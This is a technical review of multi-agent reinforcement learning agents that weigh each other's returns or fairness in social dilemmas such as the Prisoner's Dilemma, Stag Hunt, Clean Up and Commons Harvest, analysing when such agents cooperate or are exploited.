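# Reinforcement learning agents that weigh each other's returns, and whether they cooperate or are exploited

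## Learning agents, social dilemmas and other-regarding objectives

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, so each agent's rewards depend on what the others have learned to do. If their interests partly conflict, agents that each pursue their own reward often end up with less than they could all have had. Many researchers have therefore tried other-regarding agents, whose training objective depends on the other agents' rewards as well as their own. Groups of such agents can sustain cooperation that selfish agents never find, but a selfish partner can exploit them, and their cooperation can harm others outside the group. Researchers disagree about whether agents should value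 others' returns or fair shares. Others make cooperation depend on how the partner behaves, or leave the agents self-interested and change what they learn or what they earn.

### Rewards, returns and independent learning

The standard model is the Markov game. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state once all agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. The agents act simultaneously, and in many games each sees only its own surroundings. An agent's policy is its rule for acting: for every observation, a probability for each available action. Its return over an episode (one run of the game from start to finish) is the discounted sum of its rewards,

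G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the default in Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, an apple worth 1 that arrives in 100 steps counts for about 0.37 now. Chance and the other agents' choices both affect what happens, so an agent maximises its expected return, the average over all of that. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium in this sense can still be bad for everybody.

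The simplest way to train several agents is to have each one run a single-agent algorithm on its own rewards. Such an independent learner treats the others as part of its environment. This environment keeps changing because the others are learning too, but the agent does not reason about how its own behaviour affects their learning. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a kind of bounded rationality.

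Two small games show what follows. In each, two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the table gives one agent's payoff. The letters have their usual meanings of reward, temptation, punishment and sucker's payoff.

| Outcome for the agent | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 3 | 4 |
| It defects, partner cooperates (T) | 5 | 3 |
| Both defect (P) | 1 | 1 |
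| It cooperates, partner defects (S) | 0 | 0 |

Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, and suppose that the partner cooperates with probability q. Cooperating then brings 3q on average, and defecting brings 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. If the agent itself cooperates with probability p, its expected payoff is 3pq + (1 − p)(1 + 4q), and the slope of this in p is −(1 + q). That is negative for every q, so a learner that climbs its own payoff lowers p whatever the partner does, and it does so fastest when the partner cooperates most. The partner's learning rule has the same form. Both probabilities fall to zero and each agent collects 1, where mutual cooperation would have paid 3. Neither learner ever takes into account that its own defection is teaching the other to defect. (The argument assumes policies that ignore the past. In a repeated game an agent can make its next move depend on the partner's last one,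 and then mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium too.)

In the Stag Hunt, the same calculation gives a slope of 2q − 1, so learning pushes an agent towards cooperation when its partner cooperates more than half the time and towards defection when its partner cooperates less. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and where the agents finish depends on where they start. Selfish agents can reach mutual cooperation in this game, and the obstacle is doubt about whether the partner will cooperate.

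### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

Both games are social dilemmas. According to Leibo and colleagues, a two-player game is a social dilemma if mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection (R > P), cooperating alone (R > S), and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). There must also be at least one motive to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives, while the Stag Hunt has only fear.

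In a Markov game, an agent cooperates through a long sequence of moves, and it can cooperate to varying degrees. Leibo and colleagues therefore classified whole policies, rather than single actions, as cooperation or defection. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. The researchers counted how often an agent fired and treated frequent firing as defection. They then played trained policies against each other and entered the average returns in a two-by-two table. If the table meets the conditions above, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

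A table becomes unwieldy for larger groups, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) replaced it with a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. The horizontal axis shows x, the number of an agent's co-players who cooperate. One curve, C(x), gives the agent's average return if it cooperates, and the other, D(x), gives its average return if it defects. A group of N agents faces a sequential social dilemma when C(N − 1) exceeds both D(0) and C(0), and D(x) exceeds C(x) at small x (fear) or at large x (greed). With two players, C(0), C(1), D(0) and D(1) are the payoffs S, R, P and T, respectively.

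The equilibria between the two policies are easy to see, since an agent wants to switch wherever the other curve is higher. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a game with twelve agents, some of which could "tag" others out of play. Late in training, tagging gave a higher return than not tagging, regardless of how many others abstained, so everyone tagged at equilibrium. The average return was highest when seven agents abstained.

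A diagram of this kind depends heavily on the two policies used to make it. Hughes and colleagues forced the behaviour by altering the environment, for instance by barring some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of nine test environments, used agents trained on a common reward as cooperators and agents trained on their own reward as defectors. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used a language model, GPT-6-Luna, for both roles, with one item of its instructions changed between them. Both *OpenSocialJax* environments met the conditions.

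The choice of policies can change which dilemma a game appears to be. In Commons Harvest, a game about sharing apples, Guo and colleagues found fear without greed, as in a Stag Hunt. An agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) finds that an agent does better by defecting however many others defect, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The two works picked their cooperating policies differently, which may fully explain the disagreement. "Fear" and "greed" describe a game together with a pair of policies, and the diagram leaves out any third policy, such as one that retaliates.

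### Three test environments

Most of the evidence comes from a few simple games, and three of them recur.

**Clean Up** is about unrewarded work for a public good. Agents on a grid earn 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow in a field, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a separate river, and eventually stop growing. An agent can clear waste with a cleaning beam, which earns it nothing and keeps it away from the apples. In the five-agent version by Hughes and colleagues, each episode begins with the river too dirty for any apple to grow. Agents can also fine one another, in which case the agent that fires loses 1 and the agent it hits loses 50. The motive to defect is greed. Guo and colleagues found that it took at least three cleaners to get apples growing, after which an agent did better by staying in the field. Their independent learners earned a mean return of 0, while agents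 that shared a single common reward earned 970.

In **Commons Harvest**, agents need to harvest with restraint because apples grow back only near other apples. In the original rules by Perolat and colleagues, an empty spot regrows an apple with probability 0.1 per step if more than four apples are within two squares, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and never with none. Eating the last apple in a patch therefore destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. A lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, so the task is learnable. Twelve independent learners did well at first, while they were still inefficient at collecting apples. After about 900 episodes they had become efficient enough to strip the map halfway through an episode, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

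They later recovered. The original game has a time-out beam that removes an agent for 25 steps, and the agents learned to fire it at each other when competing for scarce apples. With fewer agents harvesting, the apples lasted, and total returns rose slightly above their early level. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the policies were much less sustainable. Selfish learners can therefore escape the tragedy, though here they did it by temporarily removing each other. Many later versions replace the time-out beam with the fining beam from Clean Up, which matters when comparing results. In the open map of Guo and colleagues, independent learners earned 67, compared with 420 under a common reward, and a single defector badly hurt everyone else.

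**Escape Room**, introduced in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020), is a game with no map to explore, in which some agents must give up reward so that others can leave. A door opens only while M of the N agents pull a lever. An agent earns 10 for going through the open door and loses 1 for pulling the lever. In the original version, an agent also loses 1 for every change of position while too few agents are at the lever. Independent learners finished that version with a negative total, because they either stayed put or rushed to a closed door. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) penalizes only pulling the lever and sets M at half the group, rounded up. Its independent learners never pulled the lever and earned 0. The best possible total is 10(N − M) − M, or 17 with five agents.

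Escape Room is harsher on cooperators than the other two games. A cleaner in Clean Up can eat apples afterwards, whereas an agent at the lever ends the episode at −1, below the 0 it would have had if nobody had cooperated. If all five agents pull the lever, each gets −1. The game fits the definition of a social dilemma only if "cooperate" means taking turns, in which case an agent that spends three episodes in five at the lever and two at the door averages 3.4 per episode.

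### Objectives that include others

An other-regarding agent runs the same learning algorithm on a different target. Mohamed and colleagues write it as the agent's own reward plus a social term,

uᵢ = rᵢ + Fᵢ(e₁, …, e_N),

where eⱼ measures how well agent j is doing. The choice of F fixes the kind of concern. A weighted sum of one's own and the other's outcome, (1 − λ) × own + λ × other's, makes an agent benevolent to the degree λ, and inequity aversion subtracts a penalty for earning more or less than others. The environment goes on paying every agent exactly as before. Only what the agent learns from has changed, so an other-regarding agent can score well on its own objective while collecting very little actual reward.

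It also matters whether eⱼ stands for the other agent's current reward or its expected return. With a weighted sum, both choices lead to the same objective, because the discounted sum of (1 − λ)rᵢ + λrⱼ over an episode is (1 − λ)Gᵢ + λGⱼ. But a fairness objective depends on the choice. Suppose that two agents take turns eating one apple per step for 1,000 steps. At every step one agent gets an apple and the other gets none, so a penalty on step-by-step differences would apply 1,000 times, even though each agent ends with 500 apples.

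Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing rewards over time, making eⱼ a running sum of j's past rewards in which older rewards count for less. This handles turn-taking but ignores future rewards. An agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor because it has earned nothing, even though apples are about to grow for it, while the agent that has just eaten an apple looks rich. When Mohamed and colleagues gave agents these sums and a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating and harvested nothing in any of the tuning runs.

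*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses the agents' future returns in the social term instead of their rewards. Mohamed and colleagues keep the running sum and add a forecast. Each agent computes the forecast with its own value estimate, the part of the learner that predicts future return from a given position. With the forecast, and with estimates of the others' rewards in place of the true ones, their inequity-averse agents shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. But when the agents saw only a window around themselves, the same forecast caused cooperation to break down under inequity aversion.

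### What counts as exploitation

A partner exploits an agent when the partner gains by defecting while the agent keeps cooperating, and the agent earns less than it could by protecting itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner earns 5 by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating, a gain of 2. The harm to the agent can be measured in two ways, which can give different results.

The payoff gap is the difference between the agent's payoff and its partner's. A cooperator that meets a defector gets 0 while the defector gets 5, so the gap is 5. The other measure is how far the agent's payoff falls short of the most it could have guaranteed itself, whatever the partner did. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so the cooperator's loss is 1.

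If the partner defects only half the time, the unconditional cooperator averages 1.5 and the partner 4. The gap is still 2.5, but the agent is above its safe level of 1, so it has lost nothing on the second measure. It could have averaged 3 by always defecting if the partner had not responded. The fair benchmark could be either that 3 or the guaranteed 1, depending on how the partner would react, and a partner that is also learning probably would react. The guaranteed return is the more cautious choice. Nobody can compute it exactly in a large Markov game, but the return of a self-interested agent in the same position is a practical substitute.

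A gap on its own does not prove exploitation either. In Clean Up, the most productive group that Mohamed and colleagues trained consisted entirely of benevolent agents that saw each other's true rewards. Together they gathered 1,530 apples, but the richest ate a third of them, the poorest earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Collective return is only a total and does not show this split, so Mohamed and colleagues also report the lowest individual return and the Nash welfare, a geometric mean that falls towards zero if any agent is left with nothing. This group's Nash welfare was 70, while its average return was about 300.

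Some published claims about exploitability rest on neither measure. Hughes and colleagues call their agents that are averse to being ahead "quite exploitable" because cooperation needed a whole population of them. That shows how fragile the group's success was, but not how much any one of those agents would lose to a selfish partner.

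## The view that agents should value each other's returns

The most direct way to make a learning agent cooperate is to train it on a weighted sum of its own return and its partner's,

U = (1 − λ) × own + λ × other's.

An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 0.5 counts both returns equally, and one with λ = 1 ignores its own. If both agents have λ = 0.5, they maximise the same quantity, which is half of their collective return. Neither can then gain by moving away from the best joint outcome, so that outcome is always an equilibrium.

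When agents value each other's returns, the designer does not have to decide which actions count as cooperation. In Clean Up, an agent that values the others' apples has a reason to clean the river even if nobody thought to reward cleaning. A conditional cooperator has to recognise defection before it can respond, which is hard when cooperation takes a long sequence of moves. Its threat to retaliate also works only on partners it will meet again, whereas an agent that values its partner's return has a reason to cooperate even in a game played once.

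How large λ must be depends on the game. To measure this, Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a share α of everyone's total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest α at which the outcome with the highest total payoff becomes an equilibrium. Any larger α also works. For two players, own + α × (own + other's) is the weighted sum above, rescaled, with λ = α/(1 + 2α), which stays below 0.5 however large α becomes.

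### How much weight a Prisoner's Dilemma needs

Suppose first that the partner cooperates. If the agent cooperates too, both earn R and U = R. If it defects, it earns T and the partner earns S, so U = (1 − λ)T + λS. Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − λ)T + λS, or

λ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

Now suppose that the partner defects. Cooperating gives U = (1 − λ)S + λT, and defecting gives U = P. Cooperating is at least as good when

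λ ≥ (P − S)/(T − S).

The two thresholds can come in either order.

| Payoffs T, R, P, S | Cooperates with a cooperator from | Cooperates with a defector from |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.2 |
| 5, 4, 3, 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 |

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, any weight λ large enough to secure mutual cooperation also makes the agent cooperate with a defector. Weights between 0.2 and 0.4 are worse, because the agent then cooperates only with defectors. If its partner cooperates with probability q, a learner follows the slope 5λ − 1 − q, compared with −(1 + q) for a selfish learner. At λ = 0.5 the slope is always positive, so the agent learns to cooperate with anyone. At λ = 0.3 the slope is 0.5 − q, so the agent moves towards cooperation when its partner mostly defects and towards defection when its partner mostly cooperates. If two such learners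 start with slightly different probabilities of cooperating, the difference grows until one is exploiting the other.

With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, an agent whose weight λ on its partner's return is between 0.2 and 0.6 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, without any rule about retaliation. At λ = 0.4 the slope is 2q − 1, the same as for a selfish learner in the Stag Hunt, so weighing the partner's return has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. The agents can still end up defecting if each starts with a low estimate of the other's chance of cooperating.

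The difference lies in what a lone cooperator does to the total. In the first game, cooperating with a defector raises the pair's total from 2 to 5, so an agent that cares about the total has good reason to do it, even though the partner takes everything. In the second game it lowers the total from 6 to 5. In general the safe band exists when R + P is greater than T + S. A designer who wants to set λ inside the band has to know the payoffs, and in a Markov game those depend on policies that the agents have not learned yet. (In the 5, 3, 1, 0 game, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) finds that mutual cooperation stays rare at low weights and rises steeply around a threshold; a later section takes up how much such agents lose to selfish partners.)

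In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) studied a very large population in which some agents are selfish and the rest are altruists, who choose whatever raises the average payoff. They proved that adding altruists can lower the average payoff only if that payoff is a convex function of the share of cooperators, which for these games is again the condition R + P > T + S.

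Their example has T = 22, R = 21, P = 20 and S = 1. If everyone defects, the average payoff is 20. One more cooperator raises the average only if more than 47% of the population already cooperate. At 47%, altruists are indifferent between the two actions, so the population can be in equilibrium there, with an average of about 16. That equilibrium is unstable, because one extra cooperator would lead all the altruists to cooperate, but a stable equilibrium can also have a low average. If 60% of the population are altruists and all of them cooperate, the average is 16.3. No altruist wants to stop, because a single defection would lower the average further. They would all have to stop together to get back to 20. Altruists who cooperate raise the average above 20 only when they make up more than 94% of the population.

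A weight that protects an agent against one known defector may not protect a population of altruists who must each act the same way towards everyone. Hill and colleagues prove that the average payoff does not fall in games with payoffs like 5, 3, 1 and 0, but defectors may get most of the gains.

### Why one prosocial agent can help itself

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) argued in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* that an agent in a Stag Hunt can benefit from valuing its partner's return, even if its designer cares only about the agent's own reward. In their version, each agent either hunts or forages. An agent receives h if both hunt, g if it hunts alone, m if both forage, and c if it forages while its partner hunts, with h > c ≥ m > g.

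Each agent holds a belief p, the probability that its partner will hunt. It chooses the better action given that belief, sees what the partner did and adjusts p accordingly. Hunting has an expected value of ph + (1 − p)[(1 − λ)g + λc], because a lone hunter leaves its partner with c. Foraging is worth p[(1 − λ)c + λg] + (1 − p)m. The two are equal at

p* = [(m − g) − λ(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c),

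and the agent hunts when p is above p*. The bracket shrinks as λ grows, so an agent that cares more needs less confidence in its partner.

If h = 2, c = m = 1 and g = −2, then p* = 0.75 × (1 − λ). A selfish agent hunts only if it is at least 75% sure that its partner will hunt, while an agent with λ = 0.5 needs to be only 37.5% sure. If both agents start above their thresholds, each sees the other hunt, becomes more confident and keeps hunting. If both start below, they settle on foraging. If one starts above and the other below, the result depends on which agent switches first. If the two starting beliefs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chances are as follows.

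| Pair | Certain to hunt | Certain to forage | Depends on who switches first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with λ = 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with λ = 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Changing one agent halves the chance of certain failure. Peysakhovich and Lerer's theorem shows that, in every game with payoffs in this order, the set of starting points that lead to joint hunting (its basin of attraction) grows with either agent's λ. Once one agent's λ reaches (m − g)/(c − g), hunting is at least as good for that agent as not hunting, whatever its partner does, and the partner learns to join in. The threshold for cooperating with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same formula. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is one third. In the earlier example it is 1, because a lone hunter loses 3 and its partner gains nothing,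 so only a completely selfless agent would be willing to hunt alone.

The prosocial agent gains because both agents in a Stag Hunt prefer hunting together, which earns them 2 each, to foraging together, which earns them 1 each. It risks some bad rounds while its partner is learning, but earns more afterwards. The gain depends on the partner learning from what it sees. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that the agent would do better to be selfish if its partner always forages. They also warn that the partner may exploit the agent in a social dilemma where greed is a motive.

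Their experiments used policy-gradient learners, which adjust the probabilities of their actions to raise their objective. In the two-player game with h = 2 and c = m = 1, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. With five players, the outcome depended on which agents played each other. In a star network, where four agents each play only with a central agent, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five played with each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence because each selfish agent also faced three other selfish ones.

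In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Effort reduces a player's own return, and all players receive a multiple of the lowest effort in the group. Even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high, they coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. This is because if everyone is at effort 1 and one player moves to 2, the lowest effort is still 1, so the extra effort benefits nobody. An agent that maximises the group's total return therefore has no more reason to make that move than a selfish one.

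Peysakhovich and Lerer then moved to games with longer sequences of actions, which the agents learned from images of the board or screen. In the Markov Stag Hunt, two agents on a five-by-five grid can collect plants worth 1 point each or step onto a stag together for 5 points each, but an agent that steps onto the stag alone loses points. In their Harvest (a different game from Commons Harvest), a young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. In Escalation, the agents earn a point each time they step onto a marked square together. When one breaks the streak, the other loses points, and the loss grows with the length of the streak. A version of the Atari game Pong works the same way: both players earn a point per hit, and when one misses the ball, the other receives the penalty.

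Prosocial training helped in all four games, by varying amounts. One prosocial agent was enough to help in Harvest but did little in the Markov Stag Hunt. The difference seems to come from what the agents encounter while they are still acting at random. In Harvest, random moves often lead to a mature plant, so waiting is easy to discover. In the Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases whichever agent is nearer, and that agent usually steps onto it alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to keep away. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to hunt, to spare its partner the penalty for hunting alone. A larger basin of attraction helps little if exploration never gets near it, and in a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt, even with fairly large penalties.

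These experiments used only λ = 0 and λ = 0.5. Above 0.5, an agent can make choices that lower both its own return and the pair's total. It will give up x of its own return to provide y for its partner whenever λy > (1 − λ)x. At λ = 0.8 it would give up 3 to provide 1, because 0.8 × 1 is more than 0.2 × 3, and the pair would lose 2. At λ = 0.5 or below, it makes a sacrifice only if its partner gains more than it loses. In the 5, 4, 3, 0 game, any weight above 0.6 makes the agent cooperate with a defector for a total of 5, when mutual defection would have brought 6.

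### Social value orientation and mixed populations

With more than two agents, using λ requires a convention for combining the others' rewards. Many researchers borrow one from psychology, where social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. An orientation is an angle θ on a plot with one's own reward on the horizontal axis and the others' average reward on the vertical axis. A selfish agent is at 0°, an agent that weights the two equally is at 45°, and a pure altruist is at 90°. Negative angles are competitive. The simplest SVO objective is cos θ × own + sin θ × others' average, which is the usual weighted sum with λ = tan θ/(1 + tan θ).

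*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) lists the ranges of angles that psychologists use to classify people. "Prosocial" runs from 22.45° to 57.15°, or λ from about 0.29 to 0.61. The 0.4 threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma corresponds to about 34°, so a prosocial person below that angle would still defect against a cooperator if they followed this formula exactly.

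Because the others' returns are averaged, an agent at 45° in a group of five gives each of the other four only a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To count all five equally, it needs λ = 0.8, or about 76°. Suppose that five agents can contribute to a fund that doubles each contribution and divides it equally. For each unit contributed, the contributor loses 0.6 and each of the others gains 0.4. An agent contributes if 0.4λ ≥ 0.6(1 − λ), so it needs a λ of at least 0.6, or about 56°, even though every contribution doubles the money.

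McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used SVO to study populations whose members differ. Their objective is not the weighted sum. Each agent has a target angle and compares it with the angle of the rewards that the group is actually getting:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − observed angle|.

The observed angle depends on the ratio of rewards, not their size. An agent with a target of 45° therefore incurs no penalty when everyone earns equally little, and McKee and colleagues compare such agents to inequity-averse ones. Even an agent with a target of 90° still values its own reward through the first term.

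They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode of Clean Up or HarvestPatch, a form of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around a mean between 15° and 75°, with standard deviations between about 6° and 11°. The table gives average collective returns, with equality in brackets. Equality ranges from 0, when one agent earned everything, to 1, when all agents earned the same.

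| Population | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

McKee and colleagues concluded that diversity within a population helps. In Clean Up, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° did far better than any uniform population. In HarvestPatch, they earned less reward than the uniform altruists but shared it much more equally. The researchers also compared the median agent's return, which is low if a few agents take most of the reward. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2.

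The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion, because it did not include a uniform population at 75°. The large gain in Clean Up may come from the angle rather than the mixture, and 75° is close to the 76° at which a weighted sum would count all five agents equally. The uniform and mixed populations share only one mean, 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations did slightly better in HarvestPatch, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Clean Up. Among mixed populations with a high mean, a wider spread of angles went with somewhat higher median returns in HarvestPatch. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Clean Up.

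Their evidence about individual agents is stronger. In one well-performing population per game, agents with higher target angles cleaned more waste and more often started cleaning while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept further from other agents, which prevented crowding. Nobody had programmed these habits, so agents with a general concern for others can discover the particular behaviour a game requires.

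### When some agents do all the work

The uniform altruists had low equality scores because they had split into specialists, with most working for the group and a few collecting the reward. McKee and colleagues describe this as a variant of the lazy agent problem, in which a shared reward lets an agent neglect part of the task it should be learning. Here, some agents gave up harvesting apples and did all the prosocial work, whichever partners they had.

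Wei and colleagues found the same split in pairs of agents trained in Clean Up on the average of both agents' rewards (λ = 0.5). In all ten runs, one agent did all the cleaning. The ten selfish pairs also split this way, so equal concern did not change how the pairs divided the work, but it did make them more productive. In a harder version, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, pairs with equal concern collected 0.18 apples per step and selfish pairs collected 0.12.

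Maximizing a weighted sum of returns does not prevent one agent from doing most of the cleaning. Once one agent has learned to clean, the other usually adds most to the total by eating, and neither can raise the total by switching roles alone. When Wei and colleagues raised the weight on the partner, the agents cleaned more in total, but at the highest weights they again split the work very unequally. Adding a fairness term mostly solved the problem. With λ = 0.7 and a moderate preference for equal returns, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs in the harder version, and the pair collected 0.31 apples per step. They cleaned about as much in total as the pairs with equal concern, so sharing the work made it more effective. In the standard version, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs.

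If a single owner runs all the agents, it is reasonable to value only the collective return and not mind which agent receives the apples, since specialisation is often efficient. That position is weaker if the agents act for different people. Specialisation can also fail when the group changes, because an agent that has learned only to clean needs a partner that harvests, and a group drawn at random may contain none. The problem persists in recent work. In Mohamed and colleagues' most productive group, two agents did nearly all the cleaning.

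Mixed populations may also be useful as training partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, this time using the weighted sum, and froze their policies. They then trained a selfish agent to earn as much as it could against this mixed group. In a Stag Hunt, the selfish agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it learned always to defect. The thresholds predict this result, because with those payoffs agents at 60° and 75° give others' returns enough weight to cooperate with anyone, while agents at 0° and −15° give them too little to cooperate at all. The selfish agent therefore never met a partner that would retaliate.

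The benefit was small even in the Stag Hunt. Against unfamiliar partners, the agent trained with the mixed group scored 0.876 and ordinary selfish agents scored 0.850, on a scale where 0 is the worst method and 1 is the best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it scored lower than the selfish agents, with 0.738 to their 0.754. More recent studies have varied whose rewards an agent counts. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) placed agents in a network and let each value only certain neighbours. The choice of neighbours changed how aggressive the agents were in Harvest and how much they cleaned in Clean Up.

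### When near-agreement still fails

Agents whose goals are almost the same can do much worse than agents whose goals are identical. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) give an example in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Two agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service, q, is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is q plus a small bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same.

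If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, and its partner gets 6. The partner then does better by dropping to 5, and so on down to 0, the only equilibrium, where each gets 2. The two payoffs never differ by more than 4, and with more quality levels to choose from, that difference can be arbitrarily small relative to what is at stake. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that typical learning algorithms would still take the agents to 0.

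The example is a serious problem for designers who give each agent nearly the right goal and expect the group's behavior to be nearly right too. It is a weaker objection to valuing the partner's return, because these agents share a goal but place no weight on each other's payoffs. Undercutting by one step raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 3. If the agent gives weight λ to its partner's payoff and 1 − λ to its own, undercutting stops being worthwhile when 3λ ≥ 1 − λ, or λ ≥ 0.25. This agrees with Apt and Schäfer's formula for this game, known as the Traveler's Dilemma. A smaller weight doesn't change the outcome. At λ = 0.2, for example, undercutting is still worthwhile at every level, and the agents end up at 0.

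A larger bonus requires a larger weight. For a bonus of ε, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives λ = 1/2 − 1/ε, which is 0.45 for a bonus of 20. In some games no weight below 0.5 is enough. Apt and Schäfer prove this for firms that choose how much to produce and for users who share a common resource. In these games, an agent that deviates very slightly from the best outcome makes a clear gain and barely reduces the group's total return. Agents with a weight below 0.5 can still come close to the best outcome. For example, if two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output, λ = 0.4 recovers about 93% of the profit that they lose by competing.

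The agents' starting point is a harder problem. In the shared-quality game, a weight between 0.25 and 0.5 makes it an equilibrium for both agents to choose 7, but also for both to choose any other level, including 0. An agent that raises its quality alone gives up its share of the bonus without improving the service. Even at λ = 0.5, when the agents agree completely, neither can improve anything by moving up from 0 alone. They are in the same position as the prosocial players of the weak-link game, who wanted the best outcome for everyone and still coordinated poorly.

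## The view that agents should value fairness

A weighted sum of returns doesn't measure how evenly they are divided. At λ = 0.5, an outcome of 5 for one agent and 0 for the other has the same value as 2.5 each, so a group can reach a high total while one agent cleans and another eats. Some researchers therefore train agents to consider differences in outcome as well as, or instead of, the total.

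If the agents act for different people, the person whose agent always cleans has reason to withdraw it. An agent that dislikes falling behind has reason to stop giving to a partner that only takes, whereas an agent that puts a fixed weight λ on its partner's return goes on valuing that partner's gains. Hughes and colleagues add that when a large group is trained on its total reward, most of what each agent is rewarded for has nothing to do with its own actions, and this gets worse as the group grows. They also point out that a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards, for privacy reasons for example, but their own fairness agents need those rewards too.

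### The Fehr–Schmidt utility

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the usual formula in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often share money or turn down unfair offers. For agent i in a group of N,

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is a penalty for earning less than others. It adds up how far ahead each richer agent is, ignores the poorer ones, and grows with α. The third is a penalty for earning more than others and grows with β. Dividing by N − 1 stops the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger. The two penalties are often called envy and guilt, which are convenient labels for two terms in a formula. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β in most people, though later evidence is mixed.

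Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.6, and that one agent defects against a cooperator in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The defector earns 5, is 5 ahead, and has a utility of 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. The cooperator earns 0, is 5 behind, and has a utility of 0 − 1 × 5 = −5. If both agents make the same choice, their payoffs are equal and neither incurs a penalty.

| Outcome for the agent | Own payoff | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | Fehr–Schmidt, α = 1, β = 0.6 |
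|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It defects, partner cooperates | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It cooperates, partner defects | 0 | 2.5 | −5 |

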